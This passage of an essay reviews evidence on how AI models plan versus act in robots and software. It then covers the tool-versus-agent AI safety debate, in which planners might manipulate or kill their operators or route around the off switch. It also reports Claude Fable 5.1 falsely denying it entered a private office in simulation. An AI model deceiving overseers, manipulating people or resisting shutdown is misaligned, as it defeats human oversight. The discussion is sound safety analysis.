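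- Fly from one room to another.
- Recognise the person from a photo.
- Keep the person in view while following them.

To pass each part, a model had to perform as well as software that people at Andon Labs had written with the help of AI. The best of the 15 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so at least once in ten runs on every part except the map, where the best score was about 47 per cent of the pass mark. Its average run reached the pass mark on three parts.

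With a real drone, Fable 5's software followed a person more closely than Andon Labs' own software did. But it could not fly the drone from room to room, and it flew it into a wall where its map showed a doorway.

A single pass or fail for the whole job would have recorded only the crash, but the separate scores show that the error was in the map. The drone flew where the program sent it, and the route would have been reasonable if the doorway had been there. Some of the language model's wrong turns in the grid mazes had the same explanation. Classifying every failure as either planning or movement therefore leaves out perception errors, which can lead a good planner to a bad plan before the robot moves.

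### One model, several sets of controls

The clearest evidence about the interface comes from giving one language model several ways to control the same robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simulated arm and kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. In the most direct version, the model received pictures and readings from the gripper, chose a small movement of the hand, and saw the result. Models completed 0 to 5.5 per cent of the tasks this way. The newer ones often reached the right object and sometimes grasped it, but seldom finished the task.

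The researchers then added MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposed each movement. The language model could accept, change or replace the proposal. Every language model did far better with this help, so the earlier failures were largely failures to turn a goal into movements.

Yet MolmoAct did better still without a language model supervising it, because the language models sometimes rejected good movements. Claude Mythos Preview, the most successful at direct control, did more harm this way than two older Claude models. Supervision sometimes helped on three new tasks that Berman and colleagues made up in familiar scenes. MolmoAct never completed any of these tasks alone, but it occasionally did with some of the language models supervising.

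A little extra information could help as much as a better planner. The researchers gave the models a cursor to place on the camera image, which identified the object at that point and its distance. On ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate under direct control from 6 to 32 per cent. The arm and the language model were unchanged, so the improvement came from knowing more exactly where things were.

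Another of their tests removes perception. The model receives a map of an L-shaped corridor and must write every command for a robot dog in advance, with no camera and no chance to make corrections. Models generally struggled on the first attempt. Mythos Preview did well after seeing one practice run, and other models needed several. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded even after twenty practice runs. Practice on the short course may have taught the models how far the dog actually moved after each command, which a map can't show. But they had learned one sequence of commands rather than a general way to plan a route.

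Berman and colleagues left speed out of some of the scores. Keeping a legged robot upright would take about 83 commands a second, but the models needed at least two and a half seconds to produce one, so a real robot would have fallen before a model replied. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while each model worked out its reply, which means these scores measure performance with unlimited time. Even then, no model got a humanoid robot up from the floor.

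Every model failed to complete one lap of an office corridor with a real robot dog. They missed turnings or treated turns they had not made as complete. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin and planned to walk the dog past it. The plan and the walking were both fine, but the model misplaced the bin as safely off to the left and walked the dog straight into it. The dog caught a leg and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

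### The same situation in words and in a robot

Researchers can also keep the situation the same and change only whether the model describes an action or performs it. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models first answered written questions about the situations, then controlled a simulated robot in them. Their written answers were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

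The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the three-in-ten rate for the knife is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. The comparison is still strong evidence that a model can behave much worse than its written answers suggest when it has to work out the situation for itself. A model answering a written question reads that there is a toddler and a knife, but a model using the robot's camera has to notice both in an image of a room.

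In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had, so misunderstanding does not explain every failure. The model made these false denials in text, and neither the robot's movements nor its view of the room caused them.

### What robots could do by late 2026

General-purpose models improved quickly at physical tasks during 2026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues report that by December OpenAI's Astra had beaten the best vision-language-action models at handling objects, and that Google's Argon had taught a humanoid robot to play cornhole, in which players throw beanbags at a hole in a board. The July success rates of 0 to 5.5 per cent therefore describe the models tested then, and language models in general are no longer limited to them.

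How well robots carry out a task depends greatly on how much their surroundings change. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to February for the research organisation Epoch AI. In warehouses, where engineers can arrange everything around the robot, roboticists said some picking machines were more than 99 per cent reliable. In homes, folding laundry and tidying were closest to everyday use, and Physical Intelligence's models could do both in houses that were not in their training data. No robot had yet made a complete dish such as pasta or a salad, although some could grill meat or put together a sandwich.

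Rivière and Denain say the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to use a skill with new objects or in a new place. Most demonstrations show a robot doing the task it trained for, in the room where it trained. For instance, one robot could unlock a door with a key, but nobody had shown it opening a different lock. Robots were also typically three to ten times slower than people, which matters less for chores that aren't urgent, such as laundry.

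The roboticist who devised the Robot Olympics, a set of household challenges, expected that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he says he "wildly underestimated" what was possible with cameras and simple grippers. People steered a robot through each task hundreds of times, and a model learned from the recordings. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52 per cent of the time on average across these challenges, so completing a task once on video did not mean they could do it reliably.

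Partial credit can make the gap between planning and execution look smaller. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* for BEHAVIOR, a contest in simulated household tasks, ranks entries by the share of a task's goals they achieve and lists complete successes separately. This is sensible for comparing robots that rarely complete a task. But a robot making coffee could earn most of the marks for finding the mug, filling the tank and adding the coffee, even if it never switched on the machine.

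Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (September 2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed to robots, but robots can do little nursing or general repair work even in a carefully controlled room. Price would keep employers from using capable robots in many jobs, because robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. At past rates of price decline, that share would take 40 years to reach 10 per cent.

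## Whether the gap comes from lacking a body

Language models can describe nursing and repair work in detail, but robots do little of either. One explanation is that describing a task requires only a mind, while doing it requires a body. If that were the whole explanation, an agent that worked entirely in text would carry out plans as well as it described them.

### When the words are the deed

Some actions can be carried out by saying the right words. Someone who tells a friend "I promise to make the coffee" has made a promise by saying so, though keeping it still requires making the coffee. The philosopher J. L. Austin called such utterances performative in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). They work only in the right circumstances, so an actor who says the same line on stage hasn't promised anything.

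A computer program is a complete description of a procedure. If a customer orders a program for sorting names, writing it finishes the job, though somebody still has to run it if the customer wants the sorted names. Running it takes no judgement because the programming language fixes what every instruction means, whereas a recipe leaves some instructions open to interpretation.

Writing out a correct proof is enough to prove a theorem. Readers may check the proof, but nobody has to carry it out. Mathematics is therefore a good place to see how much an agent can achieve with symbols alone, and AI models achieved a great deal in mathematics in 2026.

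An AI model can help people reach a hard goal without moving anything. One example is the work on the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. For instance, one map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and a second map undoes it by turning (x, y) into (x − y², y). The conjecture was that a polynomial map can always be undone by another one if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. By July 2026, people using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample in three dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

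### A proof and a plan for a proof

Long before 2026, a mathematician could have written a correct one-sentence plan for refuting the conjecture: find a polynomial map with a constant non-zero determinant that sends two different points to the same place. Such a map has no inverse, because there is no way to tell which of the two points to go back to. The plan leaves almost all of the work to whoever follows it, because a counterexample has to give the map itself.

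A text that describes what would settle a question and a text that settles it both consist of symbols, and neither requires a body. A reader can tell them apart by asking what would be left to discover after accepting every sentence.

A text can also look like a proof without being one. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew the three preprints over a sign error. A manuscript with a wrong sign may contain a good strategy, but it doesn't prove its theorem until someone repairs it.

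### Losing count

A failed proof seldom shows whether the strategy or its execution was at fault. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated execution by giving language models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. The knowledge was a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The words given to the model, one per turn, were the plan, and the model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total. If "bread" is 41, "chair" is −17 and "river" is 8, the correct replies are 41, 24 and 32.

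All but the two smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models could look up numbers or add two numbers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, and their errors came from keeping the total up to date while doing both.

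The models' accuracy at each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up records that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models did well with a long record if it was correct, but worse when it contained mistakes. The models tended to keep making mistakes as if that were part of the task, whereas a person who notices a wrong total can start again from the right one.

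Models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning first. Qwen3 models that did so were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in one reply with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while some very large models that answered without reasoning managed no more than six.

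Sinha and colleagues use these results to answer critics who had concluded from models' failures on longer puzzles that they cannot reason. A model that follows the right method for many steps and then makes a mistake evidently knew the method. This is a good reply for puzzles in which every step follows the same rule, but longer tasks in ordinary life often require new decisions as well.

The limits also depend on how engineers organise the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system made separate calls to a language model and accepted the first answer to receive three votes. Even this simple rule was enough to get every move right. A few lines of code would also be enough to keep the running total, and most language models can write them. The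 model would then be handing its plan to a more reliable executor, as the writer does when a competent householder makes the coffee.

### Working out one choice and making another

A model can also work out what to do and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* using imaginary buttons. Each button gives a reward that varies around its own average, which the model doesn't know, and the model tries to collect as much as possible in 50 presses. Pressing the best button found so far gives a reasonable total, but an untried button may be better.

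A standard rule for this problem gives each button a score, which is its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks with every press. In the version that the researchers used for training examples, the bonus is 1 divided by the square root of the number of presses. With invented rewards, the scores might be:

| Button | Presses so far | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
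| Blue | 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Green | 0 | none yet | unlimited | highest |

The rule favours green. A greedy player presses blue, which has the highest score of the buttons already tried.

Schmied and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. After a correct calculation, it chose the greedy button about 60 per cent of the time and the right one 21 per cent of the time. The model pressed a button by writing its name at the end of the same reply, so no camera, motor or muscle could have caused the mistake. Gemma would have scored much higher on a test that marked its calculations than on one that counted its rewards.

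When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the rule. It could choose well between known rewards but tended not to try untested buttons. Training smaller Gemma models on the rewards their choices earned made them explore more, though still not enough. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three buttons and another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its calculations were rarely correct, and even when they were, it pressed the right button only 42 per cent of the time, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

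### Whether newer models still do this

These are small models by the standards of late 2026. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1, on situations from text games, customer service, websites and programming. For each situation, they asked a model to choose the next action from a list and, separately, to answer questions about the facts, such as whether the last action had worked. GPT-6.1 chose a correct action in 88.4 per cent of nearly 20,000 situations. In 85 per cent of its errors, it had answered every factual question correctly.

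That last figure sounds worse than it is, because GPT-6.1 got all the facts right in 94 per cent of situations, so most of its errors were bound to occur there. The error rates are more informative. GPT-6.1 chose wrongly 10.5 per cent of the time when it had all the facts right and about 30 per cent of the time when it had misread at least one. Misreading clearly matters, but it does not account for all the wrong choices.

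The factual questions may also have left out something the model needed. Li and colleagues therefore built situations in which the answers to the questions determined the right choice. Some fast models, which pick an option without writing any reasoning, answered every factual question correctly and chose perfectly when they received only the facts. When they had to find the facts and choose in one step, their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points. A short program that combined the models' own answers chose correctly at least 96 per cent of the time, so the models had the information but did not combine it.

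In a simulated household, by contrast, telling one of these fast models its next subgoal helped much more than telling it facts. Its mistakes there look more like poor planning than poor execution.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the grid mazes, correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and chose that direction anyway. Three cases can't show how often this happens, but the researchers also estimated, over 3,194 decisions, how much value the model lost by not taking the action that was best given its own picture of the maze. Having the model write out its reasoning first reduced this loss by about 40 per cent.

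Even strong models often fail to finish longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests programs that operate an ordinary computer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of the tasks lasting under 45 minutes, and no model shown in the comparison completed more than 10 per cent of those lasting about two and a half hours. Both models earned nearly half of the available partial credit, so they often did much of a task without finishing it. Later models have improved. According to *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which sets long tasks on a computer's command line, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated an earlier command in half of its first 40 steps, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. These tests combine planning with execution, so a failure could come from either, but they show that a program can fall well short of its goal even when the whole job takes place on a computer.

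A gap between describing and doing can therefore exist without a body. An agent working only in text can still lose track, repeat errors and ignore its own conclusions. A body adds other difficulties, such as friction and falling cups.

### The case for a body

Some researchers claim that intelligence itself requires a body. If they are right, a program that only writes plans is not intelligent, however good its plans are.

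In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) criticised AI research for starting with symbols that people had prepared. A chess program, for example, received the position as a list of pieces that somebody else had already recognised. Elephants can't play chess, but they find their way around a changing world, and it would be unfair to call them unintelligent. Brooks proposed starting with robots that sense and act. They would need no detailed internal description of their surroundings, because "the world is its own best model".

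A robot called Herbert, which collected drinks cans from offices, shows what Brooks meant. One part of Herbert's control system drove the robot until its arm faced a can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to reach when its own controller detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. Herbert did this without a written plan that an examiner could have marked.

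Brooks's argument shows that an agent can behave intelligently without manipulating symbols as a chess program does, but it doesn't rule out intelligence in an agent that only manipulates symbols. His example of the elephant, which is intelligent but doesn't play chess, is a reason not to require any particular ability of everything we call intelligent, including the ability to pick up a chess piece.

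The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave a different argument in 1990, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Imagine trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains every Chinese word in Chinese. Each definition leads to more words you don't understand. In plain words, the argument is:

1. A definition explains a word only to someone who already understands some of the words in the definition.
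2. To understand any words at all, an agent must therefore connect some of them directly with things, for example by picking out the cups on a table.
3. An agent that receives only text can't make this connection.
4. An agent that receives only text therefore doesn't understand its own words, however sensible they look to readers.

Harnad concluded that conversation is too weak a test. His Total Turing Test requires a machine to match both what people can say and what they can do with the things their words refer to. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he stresses that the machine must match the full range of a typical person's abilities. He counts the words of Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, as grounded. She connected them with things by touch, so no particular sense is essential. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes a related test for other species, in which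 an artificial beaver might have to build a dam.

The third premise is the most disputed. Some philosophers argue that text carries enough information about the world for a model's words to refer to things. Even if Harnad is right, the argument is about whether the model understands its words, not whether its plan will work. A person who reads "press the left-hand button" can connect the words to the button, whether or not the writer could. A camera might also connect a model's words to things, even if the model has no arms or legs.

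Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins (2026) argue in *Elephants Still Don't Play Chess* that ChatGPT lacks a facet of intelligence that crows, dogs and three-year-olds have, which is using detailed perception and movement to reach a goal in the physical world. When Tellex and her nephew set up a *Star Wars* chess set, they could not tell whether Chewbacca was a knight or a bishop until they picked him up and found a small knight printed on the base. ChatGPT could not reliably identify the pieces from a photo of the board either. It could ask a person to turn one over, but it could not turn one over itself.

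This example combines two abilities, knowing what to find out and being able to move the piece. Gemma 2 could press an untried button by naming it, and had often worked out that it should, but it usually pressed a different one. An agent can therefore fail to gather information even when nothing physical prevents it. A model that asks someone to turn over Chewbacca has identified what it needs to know, even if it can't move the piece itself.

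Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*, an April 2026 post introducing Tellex and Watkins's longer argument, compares language models to sophisticated calculators for words and denies that they are truly intelligent. That conclusion needs the extra premise that no agent is intelligent without the physical facet of intelligence. The post's claim that conversation is not a sufficient test is better supported, since a machine could converse well and still be unable to find a cup.

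There is also evidence that movement helps animals learn. *Position: A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) cites a 1963 experiment with pairs of kittens on a carousel. One kitten in each pair controlled the movement and the other rode along, so both saw much the same things, but only the active kitten's vision developed normally. This is good evidence about how kittens learn to see, but a machine may learn differently.

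### The case for grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept much of Harnad's argument but reject the need for a body. By grounding, they mean giving symbols consistent meanings that depend on something outside the symbols. By embodiment, they mean being present in physical space. They count an agent as intelligent if it has four properties, and argue that a program could have them all:

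| Property | Does it need grounding? | How a program could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes | Something outside the program makes some situations better than others |
| Prediction | No | Language models already predict text from patterns in text |
| Understanding causes | Yes | The program changes a file or website and observes the result |
| Learning from experience | Yes | It improves by trial and error, as programs for chess and Go do |

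Ma and Narayanan's argument gives more support to their claim that intelligence doesn't require a body than to their claim that it requires grounding. If the four properties are enough for intelligence and a program without a body can have them, then intelligence doesn't require a body. To show that intelligence requires grounding, they also need to show that the properties are necessary, but they mainly argue that the four together would satisfy five well-known definitions. They acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

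They also concede that intelligent machines will probably come first from embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. They accept that a body may be the only practical way to acquire a feel for physical things, but deny that an agent needs this feel if it never deals with such things. That is reasonable for an agent that edits software, but it is less helpful for one that has to plan how to make a cup of coffee.

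Both papers require an agent to act and observe what happens, and part of their disagreement is over whether to call this having a body. Paolo and colleagues count a network router as embodied if it senses traffic, acts on it and learns from the results. By that standard, the program that Ma and Narayanan describe as having no body might well have one.

Tan and Jaiswal claim in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that general AI requires a body, and that a body is the key to demonstrating general AI convincingly. Someone could reject the first claim and still think that a robot making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen would be more convincing than any conversation.

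### A paralysed person in the kitchen

Suppose a woman paralysed from the neck down directs a helper making coffee. She watches his hands, sends him to a higher cupboard and tells him to stop pouring before the cup overflows. Few people would call her less intelligent than someone who made the coffee with his own hands. Her case refutes the claim that an intelligent agent must be able to move its own limbs.

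Brooks and Harnad don't have to make that claim. The paralysed woman sees, hears and speaks with a body, and if an accident paralysed her as an adult, she may have handled thousands of cups. Even if she has been paralysed since birth, she can recognise a cup by sight, so Harnad's argument gives no reason to doubt that she understands the word "cup".

We can also change what she learns while the helper works:

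| How she directs the helper | What she can correct |
|---|---|
| In the kitchen | Anything she sees going wrong |
| By telephone from another room | Anything the helper notices and reports |
| By a letter written beforehand | Nothing once the helper has started |

A person with healthy arms who directed the helper by letter would have no advantage over her. Both lack feedback, and being able to use their arms would not provide it unless they went into the kitchen.

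Her case only partly supports Ma and Narayanan, because she has senses and the helper has hands. Making the coffee still takes a body, even if it doesn't have to be the planner's. Ma and Narayanan imagine a program that earns money online, helped by a person who only follows its direct instructions. But people who follow instructions usually contribute more than that. The woman's helper knows how to hold a wet cup without being told. If he were replaced by a robot arm that had to be told the exact force for each finger, her directions would fail, although she would be just as intelligent.

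She could also play with Tellex's chess set by asking the helper to turn over Chewbacca and show her the base. ChatGPT can make the same request, and can use the answer if somebody sends it a photo. Neither could turn the piece over alone. Needing help with this doesn't make the woman less intelligent, so it can't by itself show that the model is less intelligent.

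## Whether a system that only writes plans differs from one that acts

A planner who leaves all the acting to a helper is no less intelligent for it. Some researchers hope the same arrangement would make a very capable AI safer, because people could read its plans and decide which to carry out. Others reply that a system that writes such plans hardly differs from one that acts on them. They may mean that the two are equally intelligent, that they are equally dangerous, or that one is easily turned into the other, and an argument for one of these claims may give little support to the others.

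### Google Maps and tool AI

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, criticised the organisation now called MIRI for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. In this dispute, "agent" means a program that carries out the actions it chooses, which is narrower than the meaning used so far.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can follow, change or ignore. Karnofsky thought that a far more capable AI could work in the same way. A tool and an agent would both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool would then display that action and its likely results, while the agent would carry out the action. Programmers could choose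 either second step, as they could with nearly all existing software. Since the tool would be instructed only to calculate and display, not to bring anything about, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

Yudkowsky replied that year that displaying a plan can be much harder than it sounds. Deep Blue could recommend moving a pawn, but its reason would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted. Someone would therefore have to define what counts as a good explanation, and a program searching for explanations that fit the definition might find terrible ones. A commenter imagined a patient asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. A program that picks its answer by the predicted result might tell the patient that death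 is certain and near, because the patient might then despair and die, which would end the disease without any spending.

This objection applies to a program that chooses its words for their effect on the reader. Google Maps instead chooses a route for its effect on the journey, then draws it in a fixed format. Karnofsky's design can therefore avoid the problem when a fixed format is enough to convey the plan, though it may not be enough for a cure for cancer.

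### A planner for situations that nobody is in

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed the question in written conversations that MIRI organised and Soares moderated. Ngo thought an AI might come to understand the world much better than people do while being less inclined to pursue goals in it. For the sake of the discussion, both assumed that somebody would have to use AI for a feat large enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. Yudkowsky's stand-in for such a feat was building microscopic machines that melt the processors AI runs on.

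Ngo suggested a system that only writes plans down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how it would select them. He saw no obvious gain in safety if a person read a DNA sequence and retyped it into an email instead of letting the system send it straight to a laboratory. When Ngo asked whether a planner had to aim at outcomes at all, Yudkowsky compared this to asking for "nonwet water". In plain words, his argument runs:

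1. A plan that would work is a path through time that ends in a particular outcome.
2. When the goal is hard, very few paths lead to it, so finding one takes a powerful search through actions and their consequences.
3. The search is the same whether someone gives it an imaginary situation or the actual one.
4. Given the actual situation, a search that powerful is very dangerous.
5. Most of the danger therefore lies in the planning, and not in some further drive to act.

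Ngo used a hypothetical planner to try to identify how a system that only writes plans differs from one that acts. People give the planner a goal and describe a situation they are not in. Its answer would achieve the goal in that situation, but the planner is not trying to achieve anything in the real one. Ngo later summarized this as the difference between a system that reasons about how to reach a goal and one that chooses what to say in order to reach a goal of its own.

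Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and that such a system would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that training on imaginary situations would reliably produce a program concerned only with them, since natural selection rewarded people for leaving descendants without making descendants their only aim. A plan that would kill its readers in the imagined situation might also kill its actual readers. Anyone could also describe the actual world to the planner and ask what to do, without changing the planner itself.

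### One command

Soares, the moderator, expected readers to object that the hypothetical planner only describes plans that would work if somebody carried them out, whereas the frightening system carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference, but said the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from the frightening system. A shell is a program that runs the commands a user types, and a single command can pass the planner's output to another program that acts on it.

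Turning the hypothetical planner into an agent takes two changes, one to what it receives and one to where its output goes. In a kitchen, the combinations would be:

| Situation described to the planner | A person reads the plan | A machine executes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| An imaginary kitchen | An exercise | Movements that fit the wrong kitchen |
| The actual kitchen | Advice that the person can reject | Coffee or an accident, with nobody checking first |

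The command can be so short only because it calls a program somebody has already built. Such a program exists for plans written as computer instructions, but to carry out a plan for making coffee, the command has to start a robot that can find the mug. VirtualHome could run hardly any of GPT-3's household plans as written, and no single command would have fixed the rest.

A plan for the actual kitchen may also need to change when the coffee spills, so the command has to start a loop that keeps sending new observations to the planner. The loop is also easy to write, but a planner that can act through it may still fail, because it has to work from situations that its own earlier actions produced. The language models that kept a running total got worse as their record filled with mistakes.

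Soares later restated Yudkowsky's case as a claim about plans, whoever or whatever wrote them. If written instructions for founding a company could make almost anyone who followed them rich, whatever the competition, they would have to include ways of noticing problems and correcting for them, such as methods for finding a rival's weak points. Soares compared such a plan to a laser because all its parts work toward the same end. By contrast, a plan to trade five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges works against itself, because it ends with one orange fewer. The comparison doesn't show what end a strong plan will serve, but it suggests why such a plan is hard to stop, since a plan that corrects for obstacles would also correct for a person reaching for the off switch.

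Nobody can write out such a plan in full for a complicated task, just as nobody can write out a full policy for making coffee. Soares recognised this and used "plan" to include an arrangement in which an AI, alone or with some people, keeps revising what to do. That is a reasonable use of the word, but "the plan" then includes the people, the program and what they do along the way. Even if a plan of this kind is dangerous, it doesn't follow that a page of text is.

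### Short plans and cooperative plans

Ngo also proposed training a planner to give only a short, high-level description of what to do. Yudkowsky answered that he could already write a perfectly safe program that does this by printing "Hey Richard, go save the world!" That plan is correct but useless, because Richard has to do all the work. If people could reach the goal with a short plan that was easy to think of, they would have done so already. If the plan was hard to think of, the system had to understand many complicated things to find it, and Yudkowsky thought the danger came from that work.

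The reply shows that brevity alone doesn't make a useful planner safe. The reply is less convincing for plans that are hard to find but easy to check. Mathematicians can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, for example, so nobody has to trust whatever found it. A short text also leaves less room for hidden instructions than a thousand-page design for a machine. Advice on running a country may be just as short, but readers can't check it by calculation.

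Ngo's remaining proposal concerned how a planner divides its effort between solving the problem and what may be another part of planning, working out how to manipulate the people who will carry out the plan. Ngo did not think that these were separate components, but asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on the people. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs microscopic machines and spends 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. If the design took the equivalent of a hundred years of human thought, that 1 per cent would be a year. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never finished working out how to kill them.

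Ngo then asked how much extra reward such a system would get from modelling people instead of improving its engineering. If the answer is very little, training would do little to encourage this modelling. Yudkowsky objected that evolution did not reward people for building nuclear power plants. It rewarded them for chipping flint axes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting abilities also turned out to work for physics. He compared the proposal to training a system to drive red cars but not blue ones. He did not call this impossible, but said that it would not happen by default and that nobody knew how to do it.

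Experiments on language models and robots give mixed results on how far skill at one task carries over to others. Skill at writing plans carried over poorly to moving a robot's arm. But human writing contains a great deal of persuasion, so a model trained on it may learn to manipulate readers much more easily than to control a gripper.

### A list of plans for curing cancer

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* tries to make the argument without an agent. Its author, who writes as Raemon, presents a partly fictionalised conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost any goal. Most ways of acquiring resources are also hostile to human values, because those values are complicated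 and the ranking doesn't account for them. Even an oracle with no goals would therefore probably return a harmful plan if it picked one from the top of the list.

Raemon argues that a researcher who intends to read the plans and reject the harmful ones may fail to recognise them, and may have to read a great many before reaching a good one. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of the plans that would work is harmless, and the researcher accepts every harmless plan and catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 such plans, the researcher will accept the harmless one and about ten harmful ones, so an accepted plan has about a one-in-eleven chance of being harmless.

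The result depends heavily on where the plans come from. If only one plan in 1,000 were harmful, the same researcher would accept a harmful one about once in 100,000 times. Wentworth counts all possible plans, but no planner picks from them at random. A language model's plans resemble those that people write, and most people who write about curing cancer do not propose seizing a country as a step. Training a model to find whatever works could make its plans more like a random pick from all possible plans, so Wentworth's argument is stronger for a planner trained on results than for one trained on text.

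Ngo tested the argument in a comment by replacing "cure cancer" with other goals, such as beating a grandmaster at chess, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The wording works equally well for each goal. Yet the conclusion is false for chess, and Ngo guessed that it was also false for the Riemann hypothesis, though he was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. Whether a goal requires a dangerous system must therefore depend on something other than the form of the argument, and Raemon and Wentworth don't identify it in their conversation.

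Other commenters suggested that the danger came from a combination of difficulty and contact with the rest of the world. A chess program can output only legal moves, and a program for proofs can output only steps that a checker accepts. A system running a company has to outwit competitors, and one that can do that may notice that it could outwit its owners too. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at tasks half as hard or ten times as hard. He cared about how inclined the *first* AI able to do a given task would be to pursue goals. Evolution shaped people far more for gaining power than for science, so a machine might overtake them at science well before it overtook them at gaining power.

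One commenter gave a better reason for drawing a line. When events are too unpredictable for anyone to plan the whole task in advance, an oracle can give only four kinds of answer:

- It has found no plan.
- It has run out of time or memory.
- People should build and run another reasoning system, which will decide what to do as events unfold.
- People should keep reporting what happens, and it will give them one instruction at a time.

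The first two answers are useless. With either of the others, people depend on a system that makes decisions as it goes, and they have to make that system safe. The person who went back to the chess oracle before every move was in the same position. The commenter allowed that curing cancer might not be so unpredictable, since a huge amount of fast trial and error could be enough.

### Why people connect the planner

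In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools will lose out to agents because most users would rather have a task done for them than be told how to do it, just as they would rather be driven somewhere than given directions. Waiting for a person's approval also slows tools down. If approval takes half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process, and a competitor who drops the approval step will do better.

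Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, run its own experiments and decide how long to think. The essay includes what Gwern calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can refrain from every action except communicating, so it can match a tool where other actions are useless and beat it where they help. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and assumes that the agent has learned when to refrain. Actual systems often haven't learned this. For example, language models that could overrule the robot model MolmoAct did worse than MolmoAct alone.

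*Tools want to become agents* points out that a system that only writes plans has to consider everything its controller owns, including itself, when looking for the best plan. If the system is the most capable thing available, the best plan may be to let it act.

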